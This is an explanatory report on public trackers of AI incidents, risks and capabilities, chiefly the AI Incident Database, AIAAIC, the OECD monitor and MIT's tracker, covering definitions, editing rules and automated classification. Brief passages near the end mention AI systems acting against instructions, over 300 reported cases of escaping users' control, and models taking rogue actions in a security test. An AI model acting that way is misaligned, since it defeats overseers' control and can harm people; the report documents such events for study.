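# Community-run trackers of AI incidents, risks and capabilities, and what they show about AI progress

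## What are AI trackers, and who runs them?

An AI tracker is a public, regularly updated record of artificial intelligence systems or their effects. Most are databases that anyone can search or download, and each entry describes a single model, product, risk or event. Volunteers, nonprofits, university groups and a few public bodies compile them, mainly from published material such as news articles, court filings and company announcements. Some accept contributions from the public, but others are run by a small research team, so the usual description "community-run" is only loosely accurate.

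Nearly all AI trackers address one of four questions: what AI models can do, where people are using AI, what could go wrong, and what has gone wrong.

Capability trackers cover what AI models can do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs a large one in which each entry covers one model. The entry gives the model's name, developer and release date. Where Epoch's researchers can work it out, it also gives the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Companion data give models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models.

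Each entry in a deployment tracker usually covers a product or an application. Academic researchers compile the AI Agent Index, which covers AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Each entry lists the agent's developer, its purpose, its underlying model and whatever the developer has disclosed about safety testing.

A risk tracker can include risks that have not yet happened. For the MIT AI Risk Repository, researchers collected descriptions of risks from earlier publications and labeled each risk by cause and subject. According to a summary by the AI Incident Database, the cause labels show whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Subjects include misinformation and malicious use. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026)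 count seven subject domains and 24 subdomains.

Incident trackers record events, and the best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID). Its editors follow a published manual, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). Under this manual, editors give each incident a cautious title, a date and a neutral paragraph of about 500 characters. They then name the developer (who built the system), the deployer (who put it to use), the people or interests harmed, and the system itself. Incident 72 is typical of the older entries. A social media user posted "good morning", the site's automatic translation turned it into "attack them", and the user was arrested.

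The four kinds of tracker overlap. The second large incident database, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also has pages on datasets and on systems such as GPT-4, as Jeremy Singer-Vine noted in a description carried by beSpacific. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) describes catalogues of controversial AI systems, which list a system's location, sector and ethical problems whether its harms are known or only potential. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) covers a project whose researchers reclassify records from AIID. One event can therefore appear in several trackers, and adding their totals would count it more than once.

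### The aviation and software precedents

Sean McGregor, the machine learning researcher who started AIID, had two older systems in mind, and took something different from each.

The idea of learning from events came from aviation. Partnership on AI's announcement *When AI Systems Fail* explains that in aviation an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly put out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them while they do so. The industry collects reports of both, because a fire that hurt nobody can expose the same faulty wiring as one that did. The announcement credits decades of improvements prompted by incidents with a steep fall in fatalities since 1970. Aircraft, navigation and training also improved over those decades, only partly because of incident reports,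 so the fall is encouraging but doesn't show how much the record-keeping achieved by itself.

AI trackers' practice of numbering entries comes from computer security. In the 1990s most security tools had their own databases and their own names for software flaws. According to MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centres for the US government, there was no easy way to tell when two databases referred to the same problem. Vendors also counted flaws differently, so customers could not compare the coverage of different products. Two MITRE employees, David Mann and Steven Christey, proposed a common list at a workshop in January 1999. The list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly disclosed flaw a single shared identifier. According to CVE's *History*, it opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries. By late 2020 it held more than 141,000.

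AIID records events, as in aviation, and gives each a permanent number, as in CVE. A CVE number identifies a weakness whether or not anyone has exploited it, but AIID assigns an incident number only when something has happened. McGregor chose the word "incident" partly by elimination. According to the slides for *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), "accidents" and "failures" left out deliberate harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" did not sound like events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific.

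The aviation comparison has limits. Airlines and manufacturers report to authorities with the power to investigate, in a culture that treats a first failure as a chance to learn. AIID began with press coverage and had no such powers. AI incidents also vary far more than aviation accidents, and it is hard to imagine one investigation manual for all of them. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) lists a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a license plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide, and face-swapping software that got past a financial identity check.

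### From a spreadsheet to an intergovernmental monitor

McGregor began the work in late 2018 with a spreadsheet. Several people who already kept informal lists handed them over, including Catherine Olsson, formerly of Google Brain, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, and a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, backed the project and announced the database on 18 November 2020. McGregor's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), had appeared the day before and argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody maintained a shared record of them. McGregor and others later founded a separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, to maintain the database.

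Charlie Pownall, who founded AIAAIC in 2019, was among those who gave a list to AIID, so the two databases have some source material in common. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) identifies them as the two that became prominent and stayed active. McGregor intended AIID for product managers, risk officers and engineers, who could look up an old failure before releasing something similar, while AIAAIC is aimed more at the public. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) worked from AIAAIC's records in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, and they criticize most existing schemes for serving practitioners and governments and overlooking everyone else. AIAAIC also records controversies, such as a backlash over a system whose owner will not explain how it works.

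The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, came to incident tracking through policy work. It set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023, and its monitor entered a first phase the same year. OECD's *AI Incidents* explains that the monitor started with press reports because many other incidents never become public. The monitor was also meant as a "reality check" on the definitions the expert group was drafting. McGregor advised the group, but it defined "incident" differently from AIID.

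### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The main disagreement is over events that harmed no one.

AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Incidents are "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim without judging whether each claim is true. A system is "implicated" if it played an important part in the chain of events, even if it was not the main cause.

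Atherton and McGregor count an event as a "near harm", which most other writers call a near miss, only if a chain of events could readily have produced harm and something outside the system broke that chain. One example is a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. The event usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because its safeguard worked as designed.

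The OECD's definition starts from harm that has occurred. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four types:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
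- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that *could plausibly* lead to any of these. Perset and Aranda explicitly count near misses as hazards.

Suppose a fraudster uses software to imitate a man's voice, phones his mother and begs for bail money, but a suspicious bank clerk stops the transfer. Atherton and McGregor use a very similar case, and they treat it as near harm as long as sources document both the scam and the intervention. AIID would give it an incident number. Under the OECD's definition, the event is a hazard because the money never left the account.

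| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The mother sends the money | Incident | Incident |
| The clerk stops the transfer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| A voice-cloning tool goes on sale with no check on whose voice it copies | Issue | Hazard |

AIID uses "issue" to mean a danger or weakness that nobody has yet tied to a particular event. The OECD's monitor lists hazards as well as incidents, so the stopped scam could still appear there, but a researcher who downloaded only the incidents would miss it. If the call left the mother badly shaken, somebody could argue that it was an incident, because Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health and their definition of an ordinary incident sets no minimum severity.

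The OECD's usage is close to the reverse of aviation's. A cockpit fire that hurts no one is an "incident" in aviation, but the OECD would call its AI equivalent a "hazard". The OECD drew on a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws, in which "incident" often went with actual harm and "hazard" with potential harm, and on the definition of a serious incident then proposed for the European Union's AI Act. Laws tend to define even narrower categories. A harm-only definition suits mandatory reporting, because it is easier to establish that harm happened than that it nearly did. For learning, the aviation approach looks better to me on its face, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

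In practice, it is often hard to tell whether an event caused harm or narrowly missed doing so. One classification scheme hosted by the AI Incident Database has a field for this distinction. Reviewers marked 41 of 100 incidents as harm caused and 15 as near misses, and they could not tell for the other 44.

In this field, a report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident record is the database's own short account of the event. If three newspapers and a lawsuit describe the same crash, AIID's editors attach four reports to one record. Published totals therefore can't be compared without checking what they count. McGregor's figure of 6,173 in May 2026 is a number of reports, while the OECD's roughly 18,700 entries are incidents and hazards together.

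A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for labelling incidents or risks so that people can compare them. Some taxonomies sort by cause and others by harm. CSET's, for example, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. AIID hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but Sidhu and colleagues found that none covers the whole database. They consider conflicting definitions more dangerous than multiple taxonomies, because people can use two taxonomies to answer different questions about one event, whereas a legal definition determines who owes which duties to whom.

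### Organisers and contributors

Of these trackers, AIAAIC relies most on volunteers. More than 25 people answered an open call in June 2023 to help build its harms taxonomy, all in a personal capacity, and met at least every two weeks. They labelled sample entries separately, compared the results and rewrote definitions where their labels differed. The resulting taxonomy had nine main categories and 69 subcategories. At the time, the repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues. Anyone can propose a new entry through *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, an online form that asks for a real name and an email address. Reviewers check each submission against set criteria.

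The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a more formal structure. Its *About* page lists a board with three voting members, an executive director (McGregor), a lead editor (Daniel Atherton), and engineers from the Digital Safety Research Institute, which gives the project substantial support. Anyone may submit a report, and the project encourages people to do so when in doubt, but human editors decide what to include.

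University groups mostly choose what to include in their trackers themselves. The MIT researchers select the publications used in the risk repository, and members of the public who want an event considered for MIT's incident tracker have to submit it to AIID. Similarly, Epoch AI's own staff maintain its data on AI models.

The OECD's monitor has intergovernmental backing and support from a private charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Software selects its entries from a commercial news service. The public cannot yet add entries, but OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an open submission process in development. State-funded trackers are rarer and tend to cover the state's own affairs. For example, US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and only the agencies can add to them.

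McGregor had wanted a broader network in which companies and governments collected and shared incident reports, but eight years later it has not formed as he hoped. Companies know the most about their own failures, but a written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit against them. Governments are used to sharing data on security flaws, but find it politically harder to collect data that could increase the liabilities of powerful firms.

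Anyone can submit incidents to AIID, but the contents of this best-known public record of AI harm still depend largely on what one editor, Atherton, has had time to find and read. AIID's leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors combined and 93 from Khoa Lam, a former data editor. Atherton also accounts for 3,336 of the individual reports.

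## How does a news report become a record in the AI Incident Database?

Anyone who finds a story about AI causing harm can submit it through a form on the AI Incident Database (AIID). Editors then do most of the work, and since October 2026 they have followed the second version of Atherton and McGregor's guide. The guide's recurring example is Incident 1558, a real case that is easy to follow because the party at fault has admitted the main facts.

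The case concerns Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm. According to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026), the firm filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 in the US bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings, citing legal authorities that AI had made up or misquoted. Nine days later a partner, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to the judge to apologize. Reuters reported the apology on 21 April, and *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* also covered the case.

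### Submission and the five questions

Submitters fill in a form with the article's web address, title, authors, publication date and full text. The site can fetch much of this automatically, but submitters have to check it against the original. They remove advertisements and menus but leave the wording unchanged, because the stored text is the evidence for the record. They also mark the article as describing an incident or only an issue (a danger that nobody has yet linked to an event), and they can propose a date.

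The submission then joins a queue. The AI Incident Database lists only two people who resolve submissions, Atherton and McGregor. The editor first checks whether the event is already in the database by searching for company and system names, alternate spellings, places, case names and distinctive phrases. Software does not yet help much with this. For example, the automatic list of "similar incidents" on the page for Incident 1558 has included a fatal Tesla crash and anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook.

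If the event looks new, the editor asks five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of them?
2. Is an AI system identifiable, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials, so that the editor need not speculate?

Incident 1558 easily meets most of these criteria. The event is a court filing made on a known date, the firm admitted that AI was involved, and the court and the other parties had to deal with a defective document.

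The third question is harder, and Atherton and McGregor suggest a "but-for" test: would this specific harm probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system? Dietderich blamed AI for only some of the errors, but the invented citations pass the test because a lawyer working from a law library is unlikely to cite a case that doesn't exist. A motion with nothing worse than wrong page numbers might not pass, since lawyers miscited cases long before chatbots existed.

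The test excludes stories in which AI is only incidentally involved. For example, if a company's AI training program exposes employees' data because someone misconfigured the access controls, the event is outside the database's scope. The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) conceded in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the answer may be unattainable.

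Whether a news report becomes a record also depends a lot on how narrowly an editor defines the harm. In September 2026 the newest entry on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was Incident 1697, about a former California police officer who reportedly used a network of license-plate readers to track a woman. He also contacted her thousands of times by phone and online. Most of that harassment needed no AI, but the tracking probably did, and the record's title describes the tracking.

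### New incident, variant, added report or issue

An event that passes the test gets a new number only if it isn't already on record. Otherwise, the article is added to the existing record as another report, as is news of a later lawsuit, apology or official inquiry. In one of the guide's examples, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a regulator later investigates, and the regulator's notice is added to the original record.

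Incident 1558 has three reports, from Reuters, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) covers the same letter but is not attached to the incident. If someone submitted it, it would become a fourth report.

A "variant" is a separate event that involves the same AI system and has substantially similar causes and harm. The database groups variants under the first incident instead of listing each one separately, and it accepts variants that no outside source has reported. When the system behind either of two events is unknown, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer to create separate incidents and link them as "related".

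The record of Incident 1558 names no AI product, so if another law firm filed invented citations, that would normally become a new incident, even if both firms had used the same tool. If both had named the tool, the second filing could be recorded as a variant of the first. Editors may also split variants into separate incidents when grouping them would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved. One failure repeated twenty times could therefore count as one incident or as twenty, depending partly on what the companies disclosed.

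If an article describes no qualifying event, the editor files it as an issue or leaves it out. A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack, for example, counts as an issue.

### Writing the record

The editor next chooses a date, preferably the day the harmful event occurred. The next choices, in order, are the day harm first occurred in an ongoing episode and the date of the earliest identifiable event in a connected series. If none of these is known, the editor can use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then the date of the first public report of harm, and finally the publication date of the main source.

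The record for Incident 1558 uses 9 April, the date of the motion, rather than 18 April (the letter) or 21 April (the first news reports). An editor without a subscription could have chosen the wrong date, because the free opening of the Bloomberg Law report dates the letter but not the motion. Atherton and McGregor prefer to base a record on an official document or, if the quality is equal, on the earliest article without a paywall.

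The incident's title should be short, in the past tense, and clear to someone who never saw the news. Editors use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit, but they can directly state what a company has admitted or a court has found. If a case settles without an admission, they still describe the wrongdoing as "alleged".

The AI Incident Database's page for *Incident 1558* (2026) is titled "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors". The firm admitted filing the motion, so "Reportedly" is more cautious than the October guide requires. Editors created the record before the guide came out, and Atherton and McGregor leave the word out of their sample title for the case.

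The description is about 420 characters long, a little under the 500 that editors aim for. Its three sentences cover the faulty motion, the firm's admission that its lawyers had not followed its rules on AI use and citation checks, and opposing counsel's discovery of the errors. Editors leave out motives, moral judgments and long lists of examples.

Four fields then make the record searchable:

| Field | What it covers | Entries for Incident 1558 |
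|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who built or supplied the AI | Generative AI developers |
| Deployer | Who put it to use in this event | Sullivan & Cromwell; Andrew Dietderich; law firms; lawyers |
| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | Who or what suffered the consequences | The bankruptcy court; the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner; clients of lawyers; insolvency practitioners; court-appointed liquidators; parties to the case |
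| Implicated systems | Which technology took part | The firm's AI-assisted drafting workflow; AI-assisted legal drafting systems; generative AI systems |

Editors pair specific names with general classes, so a search for "law firms" finds this case and others like it. The developer field has only a class because the record doesn't name a supplier. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to guess the supplier from a law firm's client list or from which product is most popular. The rule is fair to the companies, but it means a ranking of developers by incident count leaves out every case in which the user kept the product's name private.

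### Cases near the boundary

The database records AI failures that got past people. A failed benchmark, or any other error that stays inside testing or private drafting, is not an incident because nobody has relied on it. If a colleague at Sullivan & Cromwell had caught the invented citations on 8 April, there would normally be no Incident 1558, even though the AI would have made the same mistake. The database therefore reflects how carefully people check AI's work as well as how often AI is wrong.

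Service outages are usually out of scope too. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat scale as a substitute for harm, so thousands of complaints that a chatbot is down are not enough to make the outage an incident. An outage counts if it has a documented serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care or causing a material financial loss.

Influence campaigns are harder to record because one campaign may involve hundreds of fake posts, and a record for each would swamp the database. Editors can treat the whole campaign as one incident if the same actors ran it with the same tools and aims. They can also create a separate record for an event within it if that event has its own date, victim or consequence worth finding. Paeth and colleagues give the example of a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, that was part of a Russian disinformation campaign. Having two linked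 records helps people browse the database, but a researcher who adds up incidents may count some of the harm twice.

Sometimes later reporting undermines the original story. A supposed deepfake may turn out to be real footage, or a forensic report may turn out to be forged. Editors should then either rewrite the record to show the doubt or stop adding material to it. If they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify the record or remove it.

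### Why the database doesn't judge allegations

Two editors working from public documents cannot investigate a car crash or inspect a company's software. Paeth and colleagues point out that some facts are unavailable to outsiders, and others cannot be recovered by anyone, for example because a company kept no logs. Many disputes also end in settlements that don't establish what happened. If editors waited for a court or regulator to rule, they would publish most records years late or never, which would defeat the database's purpose of warning other companies.

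An unproven accusation and a formal finding each add one to the database's incident total. Readers can tell them apart only by words such as "allegedly" and by the attached reports, so a chart of incident counts doesn't show the difference. Atherton and McGregor stress that calling a system "implicated" doesn't mean that it was defective or that its developer broke the law.

The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* page invites any organization named in a record to submit its own account. For example, after a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a California shopping center in 2016, the company apologized and wrote that its robots had previously travelled more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident. The page's editors note that Knightscope gave few details about how it would prevent another collision. The 2026 guide also counts fines,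 recalls, refunds and investigations by outside bodies as responses.

### What editors learned, and what changed in 2026

When Paeth and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2024, the database held more than 750 incidents. They described four recurring problems, and the 2026 guide addresses some better than others.

One difficulty was dating incidents. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. Editors can now use the guide's order of preference to choose a starting date, but each record still has only one main date, so a timeline gives the Dutch scandal the same space as a single bad court filing.

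Repetition was another problem. A chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them in the same way, and a report on a series of car crashes may not give enough detail to tell the crashes apart. The AIID had introduced variants in 2022 to handle such cases. The new guide adds the rule for campaigns and a warning not to create a record for every post, image or transaction.

The third problem was harm spread across a whole society. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more content about election fraud to users who already doubted the result. It isn't clear that any one viewer was harmed, but in 2024 the editors chose to include such cases. The 2026 guide looks stricter. Under it, a study that reports only a pattern, with no identifiable events, counts as an issue, so Incident 348 might well be classified as an issue if it arrived today. However,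 editors can now tag "epistemic integrity" as the thing harmed when an event leaves a particular audience less able to tell what is true.

The last was uncertainty. Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that the database's core editing method did not explicitly deal with it. One of the taxonomies did, by marking each fact about a failure as "known" or "potential". The guide now covers how to word disputed claims and when to add a note explaining a doubtful date or attribution. Disagreement between reviewers is harder to remove. The CSET taxonomy team repeatedly refined its definitions and examples, but its reviewers still classified some incidents differently.

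Several other changes in the guide aim to keep records readable and consistent. Titles must now identify unfamiliar towns and people. Editors should use the new label "AI agent systems" only if there is evidence that a system carried out several consequential steps, regardless of how it is marketed. Editors who use AI tools for research must open the original source for every quotation, date or web address that a tool supplies.

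Old records do not change automatically when the editing rules change. Atherton and McGregor sensibly want any large cleanup to be a planned project with a record of what changed, but until that happens the database will mix entries written under different rules. An apparent shift in the kinds of harm between 2023 and 2026 could therefore be partly due to changes in editing.

### How AIAAIC's volunteers work

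The AIAAIC repository began as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later opened to the public, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. AIAAIC publishes its entries in an online spreadsheet that anyone can copy and filter.

The best-documented volunteer work at AIAAIC is on its categories. By 2024 the repository drew on an estimated 10,000 or more news stories, legal documents and other sources, and the old categories were making it hard to manage. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, the volunteers first asked about 50 people what they wanted from the repository, then built an open-source tool for labelling sample entries. They settled questions by "rough consensus", a practice from internet engineering in which a group moves on once it has dealt with serious objections, even if some members still disagree.

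Two dozen people from different countries and professions should catch assumptions that two editors would share. AIID's advantage is that it has published detailed rules for individual records, so an outsider can check each choice in an entry like Incident 1558. The AIAAIC group tested whether volunteers could agree on what kind of harm an entry described, which is a separate question from whether the entry belonged in the repository.

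AIAAIC is also less open in that only premium members could filter its spreadsheet by impact, according to its own description in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*.

### How big is the database?

eDiscovery Today's *The AI Incident Database* (2026) describes a confusing attempt in June 2026 to work out the size of AIID. The site had at least 1,500 incidents, but a search returned 6,330 results. Issues seemed at first to account for the rest, but there were only 403 of them.

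The 6,330 results were reports, of which 403 were issue reports. The other 5,927 were attached to incidents, an average of roughly four per incident. The number varies widely. For example, Incident 1558 has three reports, while an old case about defamation through a search engine's autocomplete has 27. The average is only approximate because one article can support several incidents.

Identification numbers are a third kind of figure, and they are higher than the totals. By 19 September 2026 the newest incident was number 1697 and the newest report was number 7977, compared with a total of 6,330 reports in June. New submissions over the summer explain only part of that difference. The total grew by about six reports a day between mid-May and early June, and at that pace it would have reached only about 6,900 by 19 September. Most of the remaining report numbers probably don't correspond to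 a public report. Incident numbers also have gaps, because editors retire a number when they merge two records of the same event.

An incident with a high number may be old. Incidents 1690 and 1691 both entered the database in September 2026, but the first concerns a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest made the news in October 2022, and the second a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024. Anyone plotting incidents over time has to choose between the date of the event and the date of entry, which partly reflects how busy the editors were.

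### People, money and changing totals

The database has roughly tripled since May 2023, when it passed 500 incidents, but the editing team has shrunk to two. *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023) introduced four editors, two of them volunteers. Half of the active editors at the time had earned their positions by submitting many good reports. Lam found it hardest to decide whether something was an incident, while Atherton struggled to establish the order of events, who had deployed the system and exactly who had suffered harm.

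The database is also short of money. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that hosting costs jumped in December 2025, when traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. In November, visitors had downloaded the equivalent of nearly 80,000 copies of the complete database, and McGregor wondered whether some of them were AI agents. McGregor considers charitable grants a poor fit for routine maintenance and hopes that companies selling AI governance and compliance services will pay instead. A one-year trial led by the company Trustible offers sponsors early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database".

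That arrangement needs watching because compliance companies sell protection against AI incidents, so they benefit when incidents look numerous and alarming. McGregor doesn't suggest that sponsors will have any say over which events qualify, and the published guide would make interference easier to notice. But two overstretched editors would find it hard to refuse their main funders.

If the project ran out of money, much of the work would survive. The website's code is open source under the permissive MIT licence, according to the AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* page. An outside dashboard, *Safety Incidents*, reuses the data and lists its licence as CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt it if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. The project also publishes regular backups, with instructions for restoring a full copy. Other projects build on the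 records, including MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to classify them.

Backups also matter for research, because the totals for past years can change. Suppose that 40 incidents name a company as "Acme" and another 10 as "Acme Inc." When an editor merges the two names, the company's count rises to 50. Merging two records of the same event lowers the number of incidents. Editors cannot undo a merger of names through the ordinary interface, so fixing a mistaken one may require recovery from a backup. Because totals can change, Atherton and McGregor ask researchers to note the date of the copy they used. Without that date, two people can correctly count the same company's incidents for the same year and get different answers.

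## How do automated and specialised trackers find and classify incidents?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on two editors who read every submission. Other trackers avoid this bottleneck by having language models do the reading or by covering one narrow kind of event. The OECD uses software to scan world news, and an MIT project uses a language model to relabel AIID's records. The Loss of Control Observatory searches social media for AI systems that act against instructions, while the Agent Incident Registry collects failures and security weaknesses of AI agents.

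### The OECD's news monitor

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". Since November 2024 the OECD has put these events through five steps:

1. Software retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
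2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify each article separately, this time from its own text. The event then takes the most common label among its articles.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, and prefers outlets that rank highly in their own country.
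5. Software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries most resemble the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

The third step can overturn the second. If GPT-4o classifies an event as an incident based on the summary, but two of the event's three articles are classified as hazards, the entry becomes a hazard.

The last step relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. To compare two texts, software treats their lists as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. The result is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and much lower for unrelated ones. This method takes little computation to find possible matches, but deepfake scandals at two different schools may score as high as one scandal that two newspapers covered, so a language model makes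 the final decision.

None of the five steps requires a person to read an article, so the monitor can grow far faster than AIID. Its actual growth rate is less clear. On its methodology page, the OECD reports that about 1,000 AI-related events a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, but further down it gives an average of 30 a day. That is between 300 and 900 entries a month. At the higher rate, the monitor would add as many entries in two months as AIID did in its first five and a half years.

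The OECD monitor's software runs daily on events from the previous one to four days. After that it stops adding articles to an event, so later articles are likely to become a separate entry. AIID's editors would add news of a lawsuit or official inquiry to the original record, but in the OECD's monitor the same news can appear as a second incident. Long court cases may therefore be counted several times.

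The monitor can also wrongly record a statistic about many incidents as a single incident. In August 2026, it created the entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026) from newspaper reports that the Loss of Control Observatory had logged more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in July. If any of those cases had its own press coverage, the monitor may have recorded it twice. AIID would file such a story as an issue.

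The machine-written reasons for the label are also doubtful. They include "injury to persons via cyberattacks", but the entry lists only "public interest" and "psychological" as harm types. The cyberattacks probably came from a different part of the story. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026), which covers the same figures, also describes AI models that took rogue actions against people and organizations during a security test. A language model that reads the whole article can easily attach the harm from one episode to another.

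The OECD used older machine-learning techniques for entries from before November 2024 and is now relabeling those entries with the new method. Until that work is complete, any trend in a chart that spans that date will partly reflect the change of classifier.

### The MIT tracker and the taxonomies behind it

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to AIID's records so that researchers can count, for example, the incidents that involved serious financial loss. Simon Mylius built the tool during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The tracker makes two separate requests to a language model for each incident, as Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*.

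For the first request, the model reads the raw reports, summarizes the incident and lists the harms. It also assigns a cause and a risk domain from the MIT AI Risk Repository's categories. For the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list from the first. Mylius withheld the original articles at this stage because their commentary had led the model to misclassify incidents. But if the model misses a harm in the first request, it cannot rate that harm in the second.

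The tool stores a short justification for each decision so a person can trace errors. It also records the model's confidence that the reports contained enough information, and assigns each incident a risk level under the EU's AI Act.

MIT's domains describe kinds of risk and have no category for deaths, lost money or damaged property, so Mylius needed a separate scheme for severity. The harm categories come from the CSET taxonomy, which AIID hosts. The tool originally used ten. Five cover physical injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five cover less tangible harms: toxic content, unequal treatment, breaches of privacy, violations of rights, and harm to democratic norms. A later version has 13. Mylius warns against comparing scores across categories, such as treating a 3 for financial loss as equivalent to a 3 for physical harm.

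Besides types of harm, the full CSET taxonomy distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that was only possible, and includes a judgment of how autonomous the system was (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*).

AIID also hosts the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, by Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, which classifies the technical causes of incidents. A reviewer records what the system was for, what technique it used and what went wrong inside it, gives evidence for each answer, and can mark a cause as "known" or "potential". In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, the goal would be legal drafting, the method a language model and the failure its invention of citations. For an engineer who wants to avoid the same fault, GMF is more useful than CSET's scheme, which records who was hurt and how.

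A big advantage of machine labels is that they are easy to redo. *Incident Tracker* (2025), a June update note, reports that the project changed its severity scale from 0–10 to 1–5 and then reclassified the whole dataset, which by then ran to Incident 1116. Human reviewers would have needed months to do the same, and the dataset would have mixed old and new scores in the meantime.

The accuracy of the labels is harder to establish. From spot checks in early 2025, Mylius estimated that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. A few differed by much more, sometimes because the original reports were thin or inconsistent. Disagreement was more common for qualitative categories, such as harm to democratic norms, than for countable ones. The estimate predates the change of scale, and a two-point error matters much more on a five-point scale,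 where it separates "negligible" from the middle of the range.

By 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* covered 1,600 incidents, and a company called Arcola AI ran the classification. The tracker still describes its trends as "indicative", because nobody has completed a systematic study of the labels' validity. Some of its findings are large enough to hold even if a fair number of incidents are mislabeled. For instance, it reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of the incidents, and it is easier to judge whether a system produces images than how badly it damaged democracy.

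### The Loss of Control Observatory

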